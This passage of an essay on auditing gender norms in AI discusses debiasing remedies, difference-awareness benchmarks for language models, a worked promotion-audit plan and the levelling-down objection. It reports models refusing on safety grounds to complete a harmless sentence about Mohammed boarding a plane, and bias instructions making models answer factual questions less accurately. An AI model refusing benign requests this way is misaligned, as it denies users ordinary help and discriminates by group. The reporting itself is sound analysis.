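Kong describes several technical remedies that fail for similar reasons. Swapping "he" and "she" changes who appears in a role without changing what the role implies. Removing harmful content can expose the association it was supposed to hide. In one test, language models refused on safety grounds to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, but wrote that John was going to Hawaii. According to Kong, adding praise can also backfire, because stories that link women with excellence and achievement may imply that women who do not succeed have only themselves to blame. This claim is the least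 certain, because it depends on how readers interpret the stories.

Kong doubts that strict metrics for representational harm exist, but an auditor could still measure some relations directly. In scenes with a woman and a man, the auditor could record who gives instructions, who corrects whom and whose decision prevails. Kong objects to treating an equal count as the goal, which does not rule out using counts like these as evidence.

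### Can models tell when a difference matters?

Some remedies require a model to treat groups differently in some situations and alike in others. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether models can do this. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models treated differences between groups as a fault, so they wrote eight new ones, four about facts and four about values, with 2,000 questions each.

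| Benchmark | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|
| Religion (facts) | Which of two countries has a larger share of a religion |
| Occupation (facts) | Which group is overrepresented in a job |
| Law (facts) | When US law permits different treatment |
| Asylum (facts) | Which religious group could more reasonably claim persecution |
| Assumptions (values) | Which assumption about a person is more harmful |
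| Phrases (values) | Which offensive phrase is more harmful |
| Affirmative action (values) | Whether a group needs more representation in a job |
| Cultural appropriation (values) | Who should avoid a cultural practice, such as wearing a war bonnet |

In each benchmark, the right answer to half the questions is to single out one group, and the right answer to the other half is to treat both alike. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly singles out a group, and W the number on which it singles one out when it should treat both alike. The two scores are then

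DiffAware = A/1,000 and CtxtAware = A/(A + W).

Suppose a model correctly singles out a group in 600 of the 1,000 cases where it should, and wrongly does so in 200 cases where the groups should be treated alike. Its DiffAware is 600/1,000 = 0.6 and its CtxtAware is 600/800 = 0.75. Both scores are necessary because a model that singled out a group once, correctly, and otherwise always chose equal treatment would have a perfect CtxtAware but a DiffAware of almost zero.

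Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two older fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would, when given these instructions, answer that neither sex was. Asylum questions were the exception, perhaps because the instructions led models to grant one group's claim where they had previously denied both.

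Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspected that models have difference awareness but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They retested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four value benchmarks and had each model decide whether a situation called for equal or different treatment before it answered. Adding this step gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The result fits their explanation, but the extra question may also suggest to the model that different treatment is acceptable. A model can raise its DiffAware just by singling out groups more often, and Wang and colleagues found that prompts encouraging this lowered CtxtAware.

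The scores also depend heavily on how the questions are presented. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models the same questions in 22 formats, which varied details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. In the median case, the format accounted for 90% of the variation in a model's DiffAware score. That calculation compared format only with chance differences between repeated runs, so the figure does not measure how large the changes were. On some benchmarks, however, they were large enough to move models across the full range of the rankings.

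Wang and colleagues' results are also limited as a guide for auditing gender norms, because each score combines questions about gender, race, religion and other traits, and at least half of the benchmarks assume an American setting. The results are a good reason not to let a model decide for itself when gender matters, but they do not show how well it would decide.

### An audit plan for the promotion case

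The auditor begins by naming the norm. Here, families and employers expect mothers rather than fathers to interrupt their careers. Promotion records cannot establish what people expect, so the auditor could ask employees how colleagues would react to a father who took a year off, and check whether the company offers fathers and mothers the same leave.

Next, the auditor states a testable explanation of how the norm produces the disparity. If the norm explains the gap, mothers should account for most of the women's additional breaks, and women without children should take about as many breaks as men without children. If childless women take far more than childless men, the auditor needs another explanation.

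Kong recounts a dispute that shows why this step matters. A study of Uber drivers attributed women's lower earnings to experience, speed and location, and concluded that discrimination was not the cause. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan replied that women may leave the job sooner because customers harass them, may face more disapproval for driving fast, and may avoid lucrative routes that feel unsafe. As with career breaks, a norm may produce the gap through the same variables that explain it, though each of these suggestions needs its own evidence.

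The auditor then chooses metrics that can detect this process. The promotion model passes equalized odds, conditional parity by career history and a gender swap test. The impact ratio of 0.5 shows the gap but not its cause. A different swap test would help, where the auditor adds a career break to an otherwise identical file and compares the scores. To find out whether the penalty is justified, the company could look at how people with breaks have performed after promotion. But only 120 of them were promoted, and they may be unusually able because they passed a stricter test than everyone else.

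The audit should state which direction of change is acceptable before anyone proposes a remedy. The table below compares the present rule with four possible changes.

| Change | Women promoted | Men promoted | Impact ratio | Promotion rate after a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 400 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Add the 80 rejected women with unbroken careers | 280 | 400 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Reject 200 more men with unbroken careers | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 10% |
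| Ignore breaks but keep 600 promotions | 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Women and men take breaks equally often, same rule | 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 10% |

The fourth row assumes that people with and without breaks are equally suitable. Three of the changes reach a perfect impact ratio, but only one improves the promotion chances of people who took a break. The audit could therefore require that more women be promoted, that the promotion rate after a break rise, and that women's share of breaks not grow.

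An audit should also exclude remedies that require women to fit a standard made for men. In *The Struggle for AI's Recognition*, Waelen and Wieczorek (2022) object on these grounds to the suggestion that women lower their voices so that speech recognition works better for them. Similarly, advising women to hide their career breaks would improve their scores without changing the rule that penalizes those breaks.

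The company can first test a remedy by rescoring old files, which shows who would have been promoted but not how people would respond to the new rule. It could then try the rule in one of its two offices. If the promotion rate rose to 30% among the 500 women there and stayed at 20% among the 500 in the other office, the difference would be 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 15. A change in the norm would be much harder to detect. If the share of men who had ever taken a break were 43% in one office and 40% in the other, the margin of error would be about 6 points, twice the difference, so the company would have to keep measuring for years.

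The auditor should start consulting the people affected before settling on a norm, since they may know of causes that the records omit. These people include men who took breaks, women who avoided taking them and people who left the company. Kong warns against "participation washing", in which a company consults people for show. This would be harder if the company published the advice it received and its reasons for rejecting any of it. The auditor should also show employees the 60% and 10% promotion rates before asking for their views, since some may have come to accept the norm.

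### Who may call a norm unjust?

An employer could object that it hired an auditor to measure software, not to judge how families divide childcare. Nobody elected the auditor, and training in statistics doesn't give the auditor moral authority.

The best reply is to separate the finding from the judgement. An auditor can report that the penalty for breaks produces the whole 20-point gap, and that the company is passing on an injustice if the expectation about mothers is unjust. Others can then decide whether that expectation is unjust. Lin and Chen suggest deliberative minipublics, assemblies that mirror the population and have the time and information to consider a question properly. Green adds that democratic choice should extend to whether to use an algorithm at all. The employer's alternative, an audit by equalized odds, is not neutral either, because it accepts the managers' judgements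 as correct.

This reply doesn't remove the auditor's influence, because someone still has to choose which norms to investigate. An assembly that mirrors the population may also share its norms and approve the one in question. A company can ignore a conditional finding unless the law requires it to act.

Another objection is that people disagree about gender, within and between countries, so any audit of norms will impose one side's view. Sahlgren's negativist approach offers an answer. Someone who thinks mothers should stay at home with infants and someone who thinks parents should share the work equally can both accept that a break from work that doesn't affect performance shouldn't end a career. Where people agree less, the auditor can report results under several standards. Wang and colleagues similarly advise users to choose the value benchmarks that fit their purpose, and not to average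 across benchmarks.

The answer works for promotions because both sides want the company to promote capable people. It works less well for bedtime stories, where parents may disagree about whether a gentle, self-sacrificing heroine is a fault. A chatbot with users in many countries also needs a default standard. If its developer simply follows local opinion, the norm being audited becomes the standard for judging it. Relying on users' preferences has the same problem.

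### Equality by making people worse off

The company could reach parity by rejecting 200 more men, which would help no woman. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of problem the levelling-down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, making people more equal by harming some and benefiting nobody seems to be an improvement in at least one respect.

An auditor can reply that parity is evidence about a problem, not the goal. Rejecting more men fails the plan's criteria, because no more women win promotion and the rate after a break stays at 10%. The penalty for breaks shrinks only because men with unbroken careers do worse. Relational equality supports this reply, because turning men away does not raise the standing of women who have cared for children.

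However, correcting the penalty may make some people worse off. If the company ignores breaks and the number of promotions stays at 600, 240 people with unbroken careers, including 60 women, lose promotions they would have received, and 240 people with breaks gain them. A rule against making anyone worse off would block this remedy and keep the existing penalty in place. The company can defend the losses by arguing that those people were ahead only because the old rule held others back. But some of them may have given up time with their children because of that rule, which is a reason to introduce the change gradually or create more senior posts.

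Improving stories for daughters doesn't require making stories for sons worse, so there is less excuse for levelling down. A developer could remove the difference between the two by making every character passive or by avoiding gender altogether. Either change would pass a comparison of averages, but neither would give girls more heroines who make decisions. An audit can detect this by reporting each group's average as well as the difference between them.
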